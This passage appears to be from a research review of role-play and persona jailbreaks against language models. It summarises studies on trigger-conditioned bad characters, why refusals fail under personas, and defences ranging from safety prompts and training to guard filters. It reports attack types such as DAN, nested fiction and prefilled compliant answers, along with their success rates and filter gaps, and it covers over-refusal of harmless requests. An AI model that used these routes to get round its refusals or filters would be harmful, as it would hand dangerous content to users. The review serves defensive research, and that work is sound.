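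General damage to the models' safety training could explain some of that rise. But Su and colleagues also trained versions that showed the bad character only when given a trigger. These models still refused 92 to 97 percent of harmful requests without the trigger, while the matching prompts succeeded 44 to 95 percent of the time with it. A prompt seems to work much better when it suits a character the model has already learned, although Su and colleagues call their evidence from the models' activations correlational.

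Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced where refusals fail by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and comparing the model's activations for the two, with and without role play. In successful attacks, the difference between the two requests' activations remained strong while the model read the request but faded just before the answer began. Reversing selected changes at that point restored refusals, so the changes were at least partly responsible for the failure.

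This makes it unlikely that the persona simply keeps the model from recognizing the harm. The result is consistent with both explanations. The instruction to stay in character may outweigh the recognized harm, or the new character may recognize the harm and not object to it.

Chowdhury and colleagues also split their role-play prompts into three parts (the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions) and tested every combination. A part that had little effect by itself could have a large effect when combined with the others. A conflict of goals explains the effect of the closing instructions better than a change of character alone. Most likely, both are involved, with the persona weakening the Assistant's habits and the surrounding instructions giving the model a reason to answer.

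## Defences and how well they hold

Developers can try to counter a persona that weakens a model's refusals by assigning another that strengthens them. They can also tell the model to put safety before helpfulness, train it to refuse harmful requests in any character, or add a filter that checks its answers. Developers who can change the model's activations while it runs can also use activation capping.

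### Safety instructions in the prompt

The easiest defence is to add text to the system prompt. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B to act as a "Safety Monitor". Its refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, rose from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. A very short version of the persona produced half the gain.

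With a safety persona, Llama-3.1-8B refused 29.1 percent of the JailbreakBench attacks, up from 19.0 percent without it, while Mistral-7B stayed at 68.4 percent. Two smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the attacks, with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues think this training erased the models' earlier safety training, leaving no habit of refusal for the persona to draw on.

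The researchers counted only refusals, so their results don't show how harmful the remaining answers were or whether the Safety Monitor also refused harmless role play. Personas can also lower accuracy. When the researchers assigned subject-expert personas, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.6 percent to between 66 and 68 percent. They didn't report MMLU results for the Safety Monitor.

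An older method uses a prompt to tell the model which goal comes first when helpfulness and safety conflict. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), from the same Tsinghua group that named the role-play instruction attack, describe it in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*. The prompt includes two examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal. Before answering, the model writes a short note on whether the request would break the priority rule. The developer can hide this note from the user.

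Zhang and colleagues tested their defence, goal prioritization, on ChatGPT by combining 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions. It cut average attack success from 66.4 to 3.6 percent, and success for prompts that assigned a single role from 93.8 to 2.5 percent. A simpler prompt that only reminded ChatGPT to avoid harm left the single-role figure at 37.5 percent. When the researchers adapted the attacks to their defence, average success rose to 7.8 percent, and role-play prompts with several characters succeeded 16.4 percent of the time.

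The method needs a model that can follow the extra instructions. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, 75.6 percent of the single-role attacks still succeeded, down from 94.4 percent. Its win rate on one of two tests of general helpfulness also fell, from 72.5 to 50.0 percent. ChatGPT lost about 9 points on the same test.

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later compared 29 defences on Vicuna-7B. Goal prioritization reduced the success rate of an attack using stories within stories from 68 to 31 percent. Several other defences reduced it further, including one that shows the model examples of refusals (9 percent) and a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict (5 percent). But defences that work against fiction may not work against other attacks. An attack that rewords the request succeeded at least 35 percent of the time against each defence.

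These percentages depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues had the undefended attacks assessed by 19 automatic judges, whose estimates for the story attack ranged from 2 to 96 percent. The order of the defences is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

### Training a model to refuse in any character

Developers who can retrain a model can build goal prioritization into it instead of relying on it to obey a safety prompt. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama2-13B and reduced average attack success to 6.6 percent, compared with 20.3 percent after ordinary safety training. However, they trained the model to follow either priority, so it also learned to give harmful answers when told that helpfulness comes first. Anyone able to insert that instruction could presumably turn the protection off.

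Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, address personas more directly with a method called Persona-Invariant Alignment. They want the chance of a safe answer to a harmful request to be about the same with and without a persona:

$$\pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid p, q) \approx \pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid q)$$

Here *q* is the harmful request, *p* is the persona and π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. To get closer to this target, the researchers add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

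$$L_{\text{persona}} = \mathbb{E}_{p,q}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q)\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid p,q)\big)\right]$$

The KL divergence, *D*, measures how much the distribution of the model's answers with a persona differs from the distribution without one. It is zero when the two are identical. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over personas and requests.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. It refuses a request 98 percent of the time on its own, but only 40 percent of the time with a persona. The divergence is

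$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.40} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.60} \approx 0.81$$

If training raises the model's refusal rate with the persona to 90 percent, the divergence falls to about 0.05. The real calculation covers all the answers the model might give, not just two.

Li and colleagues keep the persona-free distribution fixed as a teacher, because training could otherwise close the gap between answers with and without a persona by making the persona-free ones less safe. Matching the teacher can't make the model safer than the teacher, so they add two standard kinds of training. One teaches the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and the other uses ordinary helpful answers to limit over-refusal.

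They tested the method on two small models, using personas that had not appeared in training:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona attack success | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| General ability, average score | 65.0 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Character consistency | 2.83 | 2.82 | 2.69 | 2.63 |

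The last row comes from CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark of role-play quality. Its scores for how engaging the character is and for conversational ability also changed very little. The clearest drawback was that refusals of harmless requests rose by about 4 to 5 percentage points.

Most of the protection came from the standard training. Without the persona term, it cut attack success to 9.9 percent for Qwen and 7.2 percent for Llama, achieving about nine tenths of the total reduction in each case. Adding the persona term nearly halved the remaining failures on Qwen.

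Flaws in the teacher, the original model answering without a persona, may explain some of the remaining failures. Qwen did worst on questions from Shen and colleagues' "Do Anything Now" study, where persona attacks still succeeded 17.6 percent of the time after training. The original model had answered 32.9 percent of those questions unsafely even without a persona, so its answers were a poor guide for training.

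The test may also have been easier than a real attack. Li and colleagues optimized its personas on a different model, Qwen3-Max, so we don't know how well the trained models would resist an attacker who kept adjusting personas to target them.

### Teaching the model a safe character

Another approach is to strengthen the model's default character. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), Pang, Hao and colleagues had an AI model invent a kind, honest and competent character and answer questions in that role. Most of the questions came from personality tests and a survey of values, or put the same themes into everyday situations. The researchers then trained other models on these answers and 240 refusals of harmful requests. The training examples left out the character's description, so the models had to learn its values from its answers.

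For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on ordinary conversations and refusals, using the same harmful requests and almost the same amount of text. Llama3.1-8B had no previous safety training. DAN-style and other jailbreak prompts from the "Do Anything Now" collection succeeded against it 30.1 percent of the time after the ordinary training and 13.7 percent after the safe-role training. For Chinese jailbreaks from JailBench, the rates were 37.0 and 27.0 percent.

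The safe-role version was also harder to jailbreak when an attacker supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, this attack succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against the safe-role version and 42.6 percent against the version given ordinary training. This suggests the model had learned more than how to begin a refusal, which is useful against persona prompts that try to get the character to start answering.

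Safe-role training mostly lost its advantage on models that already had safety training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed on 7.2 percent of the English jailbreaks both before and after safe-role training, while ordinary refusal training cut the rate to 1.3 percent. Pang and colleagues suggest that such models already have a settled character, which is harder to change. If so, safe-role training may be more useful early in post-training than on a finished chat model.

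On a model called LRC-4B, describing the safe character in the system prompt reduced average attack success from 37.2 to 33.0 percent, while safe-role training reduced it to 18.8 percent. Only the training included refusals, so this isn't a clean comparison between prompting and training. Ordinary refusal training, with no special character, reduced attack success on the same model to 22.2 percent.

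Safe-role training led to less over-refusal than ordinary training. Llama3.1-8B complied fully with 54 percent of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 30 percent after ordinary training. This is a large improvement, but the model still failed to give full help with nearly half of these requests, which would frustrate many users.

### Filters around the model

A guard model can check the request and the answer without playing the assigned character, then block the answer if it is unsafe. But in 2023, Shen and colleagues found that three early external filters reduced jailbreak success by only 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points.

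*Who Judges the Judges?* is a newer test of seven safety judges, most of them built as guard models. It compares their verdicts with C-SafeQA's reference labels for about 35,000 answers to attack prompts in Chinese. The table shows the share of unsafe answers each judge caught and the share of safe answers it wrongly flagged.

| Safety judge | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
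| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 60.2% | 14.9% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |

Under the strict setting, Qwen3Guard's "disputed" verdicts count as unsafe. Counting them as safe would reduce its catch rate to 45.4 percent and its false alarm rate to 6.8 percent.

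Suppose 1,000 DAN prompts draw 134 unsafe answers, in line with the average for the four models in C-SafeQA. A filter with YuFeng-XGuard's overall rates would stop about 85 of them and let the other 49 through. It would also flag about 108 of the 866 safe answers.

The filter might do better than that on DAN, because the overall figures include attacks that hide text in word puzzles, where no judge caught more than about 26 percent of the unsafe answers. Most judges did better on the DAN, false developer mode and intimate confidant personas, where the answers usually state the harmful content openly.

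PolyGuard's high catch rate is misleading because, on those three personas, it also flagged between 98.66 and 99.95 percent of the safe answers as unsafe. Perhaps it was reacting to the persona prompt more than to the answer.

Blocking a safe answer to a harmful request may not matter much, since many of those answers are refusals anyway. Blocking harmless stories with similar characters would be a much bigger problem. C-SafeQA contains no harmless requests, so it can't be used to measure how often a filter does this.

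The same weaknesses affect research on defences. Li and colleagues used WildGuard to decide whether their attacks had succeeded, but in C-SafeQA WildGuard detected the fewest unsafe answers, only 23 percent. We can't apply that rate to their results because their material was different, but some of the attacks they counted as failures may have worked.

### Commercial systems

A company can protect its model with safety training, a system prompt and filters, and testing the model through the public interface measures their combined effect. Chen and colleagues tested nine commercial models this way. The attack using stories within stories succeeded 3 percent of the time on OpenAI's o1, 14 percent on GPT-5, 27 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 percent on GPT-4o mini. All five models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the companies' current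 systems resist personas.

A model with a low average attack success rate can still be weak against role play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average of the nine models, at 11 percent across 15 kinds of attack, but nested fiction was the second most successful attack on it. GPT-5 had a higher average, 28 percent, but was only half as vulnerable to nested fiction as Claude.

Chen and colleagues found that content filters stopped some of the attacks on commercial models, but they didn't measure how much of the resistance came from the filters rather than the models themselves. To work that out, a developer would need to report attack success rates for each kind of persona with the filters on and off. A customer who runs the same model without the filters could get much less protection than the public tests suggest.

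### The cost to fiction

People often ask chat models to play villains for harmless reasons, such as writing a novel or playing a game. A defence that makes the model refuse every villain role would prevent these uses.

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play characters of different moral types. They took 800 characters from a collection of scenes, many from well-known novels, and divided the characters equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a character profile and a scene to continue. An AI judge then took off points for behavior that didn't fit the character.

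The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but don't necessarily want to hurt anyone. Models had particular trouble with hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness.

Yi and colleagues attribute models' poor performance at playing villains to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. Their ranking gives this some support, since Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18 at playing villains despite being near the top of a general chatbot ranking. But the models differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't compare any model before and after safety training.

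The models' mistakes don't always look like caution either. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to test each other with subtle provocations, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats. A model that was only avoiding harmful content would be unlikely to replace scheming with threats. It may be bad at writing deception, or its training may have discouraged lying more than anger.

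The CharacterEval results for Persona-Invariant Alignment are better evidence of how a defence affects role play, because they compare the same models before and after training. Attack success fell sharply while role-play quality barely changed, so a model can resist persona attacks without becoming bad at role play. However, CharacterEval measures harmless role play in general, and the method could still make models worse at playing villains. Running Yi and colleagues' test before and after the training would help show whether it does.

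It is also unclear whether the trained model stays in character when it refuses. Li and colleagues want a persona to still influence the model's style, but for harmful requests their loss compares whole answers, so it also pushes the model toward the wording it would use with no persona. A model playing a pirate might then refuse to help with a real burglary in the voice of a polite assistant. With activation capping, by contrast, the model playing an insider-trading broker in Lu and colleagues' case study stayed in character.

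Staying in character without producing harmful content should be easiest when the harm lies in practical details, since a poisoner in a novel can be frightening without giving a working recipe. It is much harder when the harm lies in the character's beliefs. Sun and colleagues counted the armed extremist's resentful speech as a failure in itself, but a model can't play him convincingly without expressing his hatred. Developers still have to decide how much hateful speech to allow in fiction, whatever training method or filter they use.
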